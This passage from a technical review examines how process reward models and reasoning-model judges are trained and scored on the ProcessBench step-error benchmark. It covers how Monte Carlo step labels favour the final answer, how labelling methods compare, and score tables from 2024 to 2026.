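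The annotators' own votes give a rough human score for comparison. In about 200 of the 759 flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the label needed five annotators, two of whom disagreed with it. On average, about 83% of the votes matched the final label for flawed solutions in that set, and about 94% did for correct ones. The F1 formula combines these into a score of about 88, not far above o1-mini's 82.4. This overstates human accuracy, because the votes themselves decided the labels and the annotators had reference solutions. It still suggests that a score near 100 on Omni-MATH would partly measure agreement with debatable labels.

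The verdicts of gpt-oss-120b on whether a solution contains any error matched the labels in 96.2% of cases, so the labels can't contain many mistakes of this kind unless the model and the annotators make the same ones. The labels are less certain about the exact step, and in some cases where the model's answer is one step off, either answer may be defensible.

Discarding the disputed solutions made the labels cleaner but probably made the test easier. Zheng and colleagues point out that the discarded cases may include especially challenging problems. The rule also removes flawed solutions more often than correct ones. If two annotators choose step 3, two choose step 5 and one finds no error, the rule removes the solution even though four of the five think it is flawed. The true share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step could therefore be higher than the 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

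Other teams have tried to resolve disagreements between annotators instead. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, annotators who disagreed saw one another's labels and reasons, then could accept them or argue against them. This can keep a hard case in the dataset, but the final votes are no longer independent. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the lead author settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed each label. This decided 42 of the 237 labels, including 16 of the 24 for solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. Such solutions seem to be especially hard to label, and ProcessBench contains 521 of them.

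### Familiar problems and older solutions

The problems in ProcessBench were public before the benchmark appeared, so models may have seen them in training. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) warns that a checker could do well partly by remembering the standard solution. There is good evidence that some models have memorised problems from MATH. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any.

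The olympiad problems may be less affected. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that Omni-MATH's own analysis found very few contaminated problems. But that analysis dates from 2024, so it can't cover models trained since.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the high ProcessBench scores of strong reasoning models. When Wu, Kong and colleagues tested models on ProcessBench, DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave the right index in 82.2% of cases with the reference answers and 83.2% without them, and gpt-oss-120b also did slightly better without them. On the team's own, harder benchmark, however, the answers raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy from 56.9% to 67.0%. A memorised full solution could also help more than an answer alone.

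A bigger limitation is probably that the solutions are old. Wu, Kong and colleagues argue that models without long chains of thought make more elementary errors, while newer reasoning models make subtler ones. They consider ProcessBench nearly saturated as a test of whether models can tell that a solution contains an error. Most of its problems also have a definite final answer. Pandit and colleagues count only 10.3% as open-ended, compared with 78.5% in Hard2Verify, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions.

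Newer solutions are also longer. Wang and colleagues found that Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench average 755 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and those in Hard2Verify about 2,000. A high ProcessBench score is therefore good evidence that a checker can find errors in short solutions by 2024 models, but weaker evidence that it can check a long proof by a current model.

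## How process reward models get their step labels, and why the labels favour the final answer

Process reward models (PRMs) learn from labelled steps. Human labels are expensive, so many developers use a program to derive labels from final answers. In the original ProcessBench comparison, three PRMs trained this way scored between 26.6 and 31.5, while one trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5. Much of that gap probably arises because the automatic labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which can be high after a wrong step and low after a correct one.

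### How a PRM learns to score steps

A discriminative PRM is a language model with a different final layer. In an ordinary language model this layer, called the head, turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Zheng and colleagues made their own PRM by giving Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct a new head that classifies steps as right or wrong. The model reads the problem and the solution in a single pass, and the head produces a score at the line break that ends each step. Because the model processes text from left to right, a step's score can depend only on that step and the text before it.

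Training compares the scores with the labels by means of the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σₜ [yₜ log pₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the score for step t, between 0 and 1, and yₜ is its label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A step labelled correct adds 0.11 to the loss if it scores 0.9, and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. Training reduces the loss, which moves the scores towards the labels. Random mistakes in the labels may partly cancel out over many examples, but if a certain kind of wrong step is usually labelled correct, the PRM will learn to give such steps high scores.

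### Labels from finished solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced the most widely copied way of labelling steps without people. To label step 2 of a solution, they give a language model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to the end of step 2. The completer writes the rest of the solution N times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. The results can become a label in two ways:

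- the hard label is 1 if at least one of the N completions reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise;
- the soft label is the share of the N completions that reach it.

If three of eight completions succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Researchers call these Monte Carlo labels, after the technique of estimating a probability by random sampling.

Wang, Li and colleagues used N = 8 to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. This takes considerable computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 completions, but nobody has to read the steps.

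To test the labels, the team marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and N = 4, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. Accuracy fell at larger N, which the team attributed to wrong steps being labelled "correct".

PRMs trained on these labels were useful. When choosing among 256 solutions by a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they picked one with the right answer on 47.0% of a set of MATH problems, against 45.3% for an outcome reward model (ORM). In reinforcement learning, rewards from such a PRM raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewards from an ORM raised it to 31.3%. These figures measure how often the final answer was right, not how well the PRMs found errors.

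### The chance of success is not correctness

Wang, Li and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the value of a position is the expected future success from it, and a value model predicts that value. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels in effect turns it into a value model. Because a step's value depends partly on the completer, the same step can get different labels from a strong completer and a weak one, even though its correctness depends only on the problem and the solution so far.

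Suppose a completer finishes the solution eight times from each step, and a step is labelled "correct" if any completion reaches the right answer. If the completer recovers from a certain wrong step 20% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%, so the wrong step gets the label "correct" 83% of the time. A sound step on a hard problem, from which the completer reaches the right answer only 10% of the time, gets the label "wrong" with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

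Changing the number of completions reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other:

| Completions | Wrong step (20% success) labelled correct | Sound step (10% success) labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 16 | 97% | 19% |

Soft labels don't solve the problem. With unlimited completions, the wrong step's label would settle at 0.2 and the sound step's at 0.1, so the wrong step would score higher. A stricter rule doesn't solve it either. If two of the eight completions had to succeed, the wrong step would pass 50% of the time, but the sound step would fail 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths, and the PRM got worse at both finding errors and choosing solutions as the threshold rose. They recommend counting a step as correct if any completion succeeds.

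Labels that rest on a single success are still doubtful. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formal analysis of this rule in which "correct" labels become less reliable as the number of successful completions behind them falls. It proposes judging how far to trust a solution's labels by the average success rate over the steps labelled correct. This is compatible with the threshold result, because giving a doubtful solution less weight does not relabel its steps as wrong.

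Labels are tied most closely to the final answer at the end of a solution. Once the solution has stated its answer, nothing is left to complete, so the last step's label only records whether that answer is right. A solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step can easily have every step labelled correct, because a model has already got from the wrong step to the right answer once, and eight more attempts will often include another success.

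### How often the labels are wrong

ProcessBench has human labels, so it can also be used to test automatic ones. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had four small open models complete ProcessBench solutions eight times from each step. They compared the first step from which no completion succeeded with the first error the annotators had marked. They also measured how often each model solved the problem from scratch.

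Labels that placed the error too early came mainly from problems that the completer seldom solved, as expected from the 43% figure above. The effect builds up over a solution. If five sound steps come before the first error and the completer succeeds 10% of the time from each, all five are labelled "correct" only about 6% of the time (0.57⁵). Labels placed the error too late when the completer could repair the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. For the stronger Qwen model, these late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved. On such problems, most of the misplaced labels were only a few steps off.

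*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven Qwen models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. The hard labels were right for only 61.0% to 66.5% of the steps. The 32-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics models, so a larger completer does not necessarily produce more accurate labels. Wang, Li and colleagues found a much higher accuracy of 86%, probably in part because they sampled grade-school problems, while PRM800K uses competition problems.

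### The same solutions with different labels

Zhang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of labelling methods in January 2025. They trained one 7-billion-parameter PRM on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels, a second on the same solutions with steps labelled by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, and a third on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. The table gives each PRM's F1 scores on ProcessBench and its accuracy on best-of-8, in which it picked one of eight solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote for each problem. The problems came from seven test collections, including GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench.

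| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Prompted model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The first two PRMs differ only in their labels, so the labels must account for the gap between them. The PRM trained on human labels is harder to compare, because its training solutions came from a version of GPT-4 and its problems only from MATH. It still did best on both olympiad sets, with less than a third as many samples.

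Monte Carlo labels gave the best result on GSM8K, where a completer can usually finish a sound solution. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels found the first error in 12.7% of the flawed solutions and passed only 41.3% of the correct ones, while the PRM trained on the prompted model's labels found 24.7% and passed 97.1%. The Monte Carlo PRM may have learned to treat difficult positions as errors, which would explain why it rejected most of the correct solutions. But Zhang and colleagues also trained a Monte Carlo PRM on the data from Wang, Li and colleagues, and it passed 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and found the first error in 7.4% of the flawed ones.

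The three PRMs rank in the opposite order on best-of-8, but only one point separates first from last, which is too small a gap to show that Monte Carlo labels are best for choosing solutions. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, higher than any of the PRMs. PRMs that differ by 16 points in their ability to find errors can therefore score almost the same on best-of-8.

### Why best-of-N rewards the wrong skill

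Best-of-N checks only the final answer of the chosen solution. Suppose that eight solutions all contain invalid steps, but only one reaches the right answer. A perfect judge of steps would give all eight a low score and might choose any of them. A PRM that missed the invalid step in the solution with the right answer, and scored that solution highly because its answer was plausible, would choose it and get full credit.

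The PRMs available in early 2025 often missed wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team tested them on the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench. Eight PRMs, either released by other developers or trained by the team on other developers' automatic labels, found between 3.8% and 27.8% of the errors on average. The PRM trained on PRM800K found 38.2%. The team's own released PRMs, which learned only from solutions where Monte Carlo labels and a prompted judge agreed on the error, found 53.9% and 58.1%.

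These averages weight the four problem sets equally, although GSM8K supplied only seven of the solutions. Skywork's larger PRM, which averaged 27.8%, found four of those seven. Over all 521 solutions, its rate is about 17%, and the rate for the PRM trained on PRM800K is about 33%.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where PRMs gave their lowest scores. In best-of-N, developers usually score a solution by the product of its step scores or by the lowest of them, so one low score can decide the outcome. For four open PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of the responses. If it were equally likely to fall on any step of an eight-step solution, the figure would be 12.5%. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were often ranking solutions by their answers, as an ORM does. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning their PRMs for best-of-N.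 Training labels could have the same effect, since the last step's Monte Carlo label depends entirely on the answer.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the kind of label. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying values doesn't work, because a solution whose chance of success stays at 0.5 over three steps still has a 0.5 chance of success, while the product of its scores is 0.125. In the team's tests, PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels chose better solutions when only the last step's score counted. For PRMs trained on human labels or a prompted model's labels, the product and the minimum worked better.

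Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, scored 68.9 on the same best-of-8 test, close to the 69.3 of the Qwen team's best PRM, which is the same size. When the team used the ORM to score solutions one step at a time, it got 38.9 on ProcessBench, about the same as the much smaller PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels.

### The case for rewarding progress

A developer who only wants more right answers may not need labels that record whether each step is correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step rewards should help a model discover solutions, and that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. On this view, a wrong step can deserve a reward if it helps the model reach a solution.

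Setlur and colleagues propose rewarding a step for its advantage, which is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it, rather than for the raw success rate. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55 and another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that keeps the position with the highest chance of success will keep the one after the first step, even though that step lowered the chance. The advantages are −0.05 and +0.20, so the second step gets credit for its progress. The method adds the advantage to the usual measure of success, so a search still considers how promising each position is.

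The choice of completer, called the prover, also matters. If the model in training is its own prover, the extra rewards lead to the same update as rewards for final answers alone. A very strong prover can succeed from almost any point in a solution and a very weak one from almost none, so their success rates change little from one step to the next. The best provers have success rates that differ between the steps the model in training tends to write, and some of these provers are weaker than that model.

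In experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, a search guided by these rewards was more than 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. In reinforcement learning, the rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% over an ORM's and needed about a fifth to a sixth of the samples. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved on ORMs by only 1–2% when used for training. These results are good evidence that labels based on future success can improve search and training. They don't show that the labels detect errors well, because the labels will show almost no loss of progress at a wrong step if the prover easily recovers from it.

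In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that a reward model's accuracy as a judge may not predict how well it works in selection, search or reinforcement learning. They recommend testing a reward model on the task it will be used for. They also describe BiRM and DuaShepherd, two systems that use both meanings of a step label. Each has one head that predicts whether a step is correct and another that predicts the step's chance of leading to the right answer.

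### Repairing labels that come from outcomes

Ding and colleagues have tried to recover step correctness from outcome data by adjusting for the completer's ability. They divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from scratch, and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem 50% of the time from scratch and 40% of the time after a certain step, that step's label is 0.8. They use these softer labels only near the apparent error, where hard labels are most often misplaced, and run the completions mainly on problems the completer can usually solve.

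Their best PRM scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. The improvement came from the easier problems. Their PRM scored higher on GSM8K (80.9 against 68.2), but the two were level on Omni-MATH, and it scored lower on OlympiadBench (45.9 against 50.7). It passed only 47.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, while the PRM trained on human labels passed 87.3%.

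Xie and colleagues deal with the two kinds of labelling mistake separately. First, a language model checks whether each successful completion explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it does, it no longer counts as a success for that step. This made the labels more accurate for all seven completers. The remaining mistakes are mostly sound steps labelled as wrong, and reading a failed completion can't show that the earlier step was sound. The team therefore trains a PRM on the filtered labels, replaces any label that differs strongly from the PRM's score, and trains again. On ProcessBench, the PRM's score rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after filtering and 57.4 after retraining.

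*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM without completions. After each step, the PRM estimates the probability eₜ that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the correctness of the final answer. In the paper's experiments, using the largest estimate as the prediction quickly turned the PRM into an ORM, with meaningful scores only at the last step. The largest estimate is the obvious choice because one wrong step is enough to spoil a solution, but by the last step the model has read the whole solution, so it can predict the outcome without judging any earlier step.

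They use a weighted average instead:

E = Σₜ wₜeₜ, where wₜ = exp(eₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/α)

Steps with a higher estimate get more weight, but every step keeps some, so the early ones still affect training. For estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, with α = 1, the weights run from 0.16 to 0.36 and E is 0.61, which is between the plain average of 0.475 and the largest value of 0.9. A smaller α brings E closer to the largest value.

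With solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset and a 7-billion-parameter model, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for Monte Carlo labels. The team's version of Ding and colleagues' method scored only 29.1, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the data. But Jia and colleagues acknowledge that 40.2 is still well below the results with human labels. On Omni-MATH, their PRM scored 19.9.

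One likely reason is that a right final answer doesn't guarantee sound steps. In a separate experiment, the team used PRM800K's human step labels to give each whole solution one label, marking it as flawed if any step was wrong. With these labels, the method performed nearly as well as a PRM trained on every step label. It seems that a PRM can learn to locate errors from one label per solution, if that label depends on the reasoning and not just the answer.

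Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine a small number of human step labels with many outcome labels. Their PRM tracks the probability vₜ that the reasoning is free of unresolved errors after step t. For each step it estimates a break probability bₜ, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability rₜ, that the step fixes an earlier error:

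vₜ = vₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − vₜ₋₁)rₜ

If the probability v that the reasoning is valid is 0.95, and the next step has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0.1, v falls to 0.10. If the step after that has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, v rises to about 0.82. Human labels train the PRM at individual steps. Outcome labels apply only to the final v, but they also help train the earlier estimates because the final v depends on all of them.

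The team used a fifth of PRM800K, three outcome-labelled solutions for each human-labelled one, and a 4-billion-parameter model. They then removed each source of labels in turn:

| Training labels | ProcessBench | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 |
| Human step labels only | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| Outcome labels only | 56.2 | 74.2 |

Without the human labels, the PRM scored almost 10 points lower at finding errors but only 0.2 points lower at choosing solutions. The score of 56.2 is high for outcome labels alone, but a language model had already filtered those labels to remove cases where the answer and the reasoning seemed to disagree.

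## Reasoning models against trained process reward models

Reasoning models easily beat the PRMs trained on poor labels, but better PRMs soon followed. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the top-scoring open model on ProcessBench was first a reasoning model, then a PRM, then a reasoning model again. OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher than all of them. The gap between reasoning models and PRMs depends on model size, the number of votes, and whether the checker writes out its reasoning.

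### How researchers run a prompted judge

Zheng and colleagues put each paragraph of the solution between tags that carry its number, starting from 0. The prompt asks the model to critique the solution one paragraph at a time and then return the predicted index of the first wrong paragraph. The model puts this number in a box, as is usual for final answers in mathematics, and a program extracts it. Scoring uses only this number, so a model that picks the right paragraph for a bad reason gets full credit.

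QwQ-32B-Preview's boxed answer after checking the cosine solution is 2. Before testing the identity at 30°, QwQ wrote that 208° lies in the third quadrant, where cosine is negative. This refutes the claim that cos 208° equals cos(−28°), which is positive, but QwQ didn't use it to reject the claim. After the test exposed the error, QwQ answered without discussing paragraph 3.

A model that samples its words partly at random can give a different index each time it checks the same solution. For the open models, Zheng and colleagues ran every check eight times and used the most common index as the prediction. They ran o1-mini only once per solution because its API didn't let them change the sampling settings. They also ran GPT-4o once, with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

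### The scores from December 2024 to May 2025

The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team, and *Is PRM Necessary?* by Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025). The two accuracies are unweighted averages over the four problem sets.

| Date of score | Checker | Kind | Error accuracy | Correct accuracy | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1-mini | Reasoning judge | 82 | 95 | 87.9 |
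| December 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasoning judge | 69 | 74 | 71.5 |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o | Other prompted judge | 54 | 73 | 61.9 |
| December 2024 | PRM trained on PRM800K | PRM | 42 | 90 | 56.5 |
| December 2024 | Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 34 | 56 | 42.1 |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 71 | 87 | 78.3 |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 63 | 89 | 73.5 |
| May 2025 | QwQ-32B | Reasoning judge | 79 | 90 | 83.7 |
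| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning judge | 79 | 88 | 83.5 |

The December result was partly due to weak PRMs. Zheng and colleagues had trained the PRM that scored 56.5 themselves, as a baseline, and the best of the five PRMs from other developers scored only 42.1. GPT-4o and two open models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (61.2) and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (58.0), beat every PRM in the comparison without reasoning training.

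A month later, both of the Qwen team's new PRMs, which learned from solutions where two labelling methods agreed, scored above QwQ-32B-Preview. Their lead over open reasoning models was probably very short. Feng and colleagues published DeepSeek-R1's score in May, but DeepSeek had released the model in January, within days of the new PRMs. QwQ-32B, the finished version of the preview model, followed in March. (Some later tables list the preview's score of 71.5 under the name QwQ-32B.)

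The PRM trained on PRM800K accepted correct solutions about as often as QwQ-32B did, but it found the first error only about half as often. QwQ-32B-Preview wrongly flagged errors in about a quarter of the correct solutions. The finished QwQ-32B did so in about a tenth of them, and it also found more errors than the preview version.

### Model size and training

QwQ-32B has fewer than half as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, so its 5.4-point lead doesn't come from size. Among small models, though, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 20 points higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output and scored 53.0 as a prompted judge. Both models descend from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

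Some models can also be compared before and after training as checkers. These include the models behind the Qwen team's PRMs and the R1-Distill models that Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned into two generative PRMs in *GenPRM*. For each step, GenPRM writes an analysis and a short program to test the step, reads the program's output, and gives a verdict.

| Starting model | Prompted | Trained, one verdict per step | Trained, eight votes |
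|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 19.9 | 73.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 45.5 | 78.3 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.0 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Training as a checker helped every model, especially the weakest judges. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted nearly every correct solution when prompted but located only 7% to 16% of the errors, depending on the problem set. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was already a good judge, and training raised its score by 0.9 points with one verdict per step and 5.9 points with eight votes. A developer with a strong reasoning model therefore has much less to gain from step labels than one with a small model that has to run cheaply.

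Zhao and colleagues also used the same data to train a version of their 7-billion-parameter PRM that answers yes or no for each step without writing anything first. It scored 60.0, while the version that writes out its analysis scored 75.2. Much of a reasoning judge's advantage over older PRMs may come from writing out an analysis, which a PRM can also be built to do.

o1-mini has the highest score in the first table, but it is poor evidence that a checker can do without step labels. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size or training data, and the company already had the step labels in PRM800K. DeepSeek-R1 is better evidence, because DeepSeek trained it on reasoning tasks without step rewards.

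### Votes, computation and what each checker sees

Using eight votes raised QwQ-32B-Preview's average F1 score by a large amount. With greedy decoding and no vote, its four F1 scores average 49.1, which is below the PRM trained on PRM800K. Removing the vote lowered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average much less, from 61.2 to 58.5.

The drop for QwQ probably overstates how much voting helps. Its accuracy fell on both flawed and correct solutions, which could happen if many of its checks ended without a usable index. Greedy decoding can make reasoning models repeat themselves until they reach the output limit, so a single sample drawn without it might have done better. Still, QwQ's 71.5 in the December comparison came from eight checks, while each PRM made one pass. o1-mini scored 87.9 with a single sample, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

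Reasoning judges also use far more computation than discriminative PRMs, which read the solution once and write nothing. The Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench average 755 tokens. The arithmetic a model does per token is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a 72-billion-parameter PRM reading a solution of that length does as much arithmetic as a 32-billion-parameter judge processing about 1,700 tokens. After reading the solution, the judge would have about 940 tokens left for reasoning, or fewer than 120 for each of eight checks. QwQ-32B-Preview's check of the short cosine solution is several times that length.

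Generative PRMs need a lot of compute too. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *GPRM* that their 4-billion-parameter model processes about 19,000 tokens per problem, because it writes a separate analysis of each step. A discriminative PRM could therefore be the better choice for someone who needs millions of verdicts, even if it is less accurate.

Another difference is that a prompted judge receives the whole solution, including the final answer, before it generates any output, whereas a discriminative PRM scores each step without access to later ones. This could matter if a later step shows how the solution used an earlier one, or if an implausible answer indicates an error.

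GPRM, a generative PRM, gives some idea of how much the later steps can help. When it judges a step, its input includes the rest of the solution and its own verdicts on the earlier steps. An early version of the 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.3 on ProcessBench, but only 56.3 without the later steps. Some of that drop may come from removing text that the model had learned to rely on. The later steps can't be essential for a high score, since Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 without them.

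### The newest results

The GPRM results, from 2026, are among the newest for a PRM on ProcessBench. The finished 4-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 and the 14-billion-parameter one 75.8, which are good scores for their size but not records. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B all scored higher in early 2025, but the team left them out of its table. The table does include o1-mini, which scored 12 points higher than the larger GPRM. The smaller GPRM only ties with GenPRM-7B, which is listed at 74.3. Zhao and colleagues reported a similar score for GenPRM-7B, 75.2, with one verdict per step.

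Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, had already listed a 7-billion-parameter PRM, ActPRM, at 76.0. They also trained two general-purpose evaluators, named FARE, on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of judgement, from finding wrong steps to choosing the better of two answers. The larger one, which starts from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, almost matched GPT-5 on ProcessBench with the same prompt. The 8-billion-parameter FARE scored 63.5, ten points below the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM, so training on many kinds of evaluation doesn't always produce a better error finder than specialised training.

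The OPV study by Wu, Kong and colleagues allows another comparison, using the share of all ProcessBench cases in which a checker gave exactly the labelled answer. The best prompted models, gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, were right in 84.7% and 84.4% of cases. OPV-32B, the team's own trained checker, was right in 80.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 76.7%. (These figures aren't F1 scores, so they don't belong in the same ranking as those above.)

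On the team's harder benchmark, OPV-Bench, the trained checker OPV-32B was right most often, in 71.9% of cases, compared with 61.7% for its starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and 57.9% for gpt-oss-120b. Training can therefore still make a mid-sized reasoning model more accurate than larger ones that are only prompted. However, the result may overstate OPV-32B's advantage, because the same annotation project produced both its training data and the benchmark.

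Nobody appears to have published ProcessBench scores for the frontier models of 2026. Researchers now test those models on other benchmarks, most of which differ too much from ProcessBench for a direct comparison. *Reasoning Jury*, for example, reports scores for judging every step of the solutions in Hard2Verify: 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pandit and colleagues had earlier used the same benchmark to test how well models find only the first error. GPT-5 scored 69.7, nearly twice the score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

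*LSR-Ben* comes closest to a current contest between the two kinds of checker, since it uses the ProcessBench F1 formula and includes both. Its problems test logical and scientific reasoning, however, so PRMs trained on mathematics are working outside their subject:

| Checker | Mixed reasoning | Deductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.0 | 48.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6 | 35.2 | 61.1 |
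| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 45.6 | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 17.2 | 9.9 | 36.9 |

The PRM passed more than 90% of the correct solutions in the mixed and deductive sets but located fewer than 10% of the errors. A prompted judge is the safer choice for a subject on which nobody has trained a PRM. On the deductive problems, though, GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

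### Checking steps or comparing answers

A reasoning judge could do well on ProcessBench without checking every step. It could solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the solution's, and look for a wrong step only if the two differ. Such a judge would pass every solution with the right answer, including those with a wrong step.

A judge that found errors only in solutions with a wrong final answer could reach an error accuracy of at most 65.9% on Omni-MATH, because only 500 of the 759 flawed solutions have a wrong final answer. o1-mini reached 74.8%, or about 568 solutions, so it must have found the first error in at least 68 (26%) of the 259 flawed solutions with a right answer. The same calculation gives minimums of 17% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for QwQ-32B. The real figures are probably much higher, because these minimums assume that the model found the first error in every solution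 with a wrong answer. If o1-mini found it in 80% of those solutions, it must also have found it in 65% of the flawed solutions with a right answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often PRMs find errors in solutions that reach the right answer. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found 64.5% of these errors, compared with 64.8% across all solutions with errors, so it did about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. No one seems to have published the same breakdown for a reasoning judge, but it would be easy to calculate because ProcessBench labels each solution's final answer as correct or incorrect.

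Wu and colleagues found that strong judges did slightly worse on ProcessBench when given the reference answer. This is indirect evidence that the judges don't rely on comparing answers, but it isn't conclusive, because they can probably solve most of the problems themselves and so may learn little from the reference.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by contrast, did worse with the reference answer. Its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 64.7%, and its accuracy on the simpler question of whether a solution contained any error fell from 93.3% to 87.4%. It may have begun to accept solutions because their answers matched the reference. If so, giving a weaker judge the reference answer could make it worse at finding errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

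This shortcut doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to compare. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests models on proofs in advanced mathematics and also checks whether their reasons and error locations match the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but rejected only 55.1% of the invalid proofs with a matching reason and location, so about a quarter of its correct rejections gave the wrong reason or location.

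## Prompts, length of thinking and repeated sampling

The same reasoning judge can get different scores depending on how people use it. Feng and colleagues report a ProcessBench score of 83.7 for QwQ-32B, but *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports 74.5 for the same model with one check per solution and 82.0 with about 60 checks. The wording of the prompt, the amount of thinking and the rule for combining checks all affect the score.

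### How untuned judges fail

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on the two olympiad sets of ProcessBench without training them to check solutions. Each model critiqued the steps, then answered yes or no on whether the solution was correct. The paper's F1 scores measure only that verdict, so they aren't comparable with ProcessBench F1. In some cases, changing a few words of the instruction moved the score by up to 3 or 4 points.

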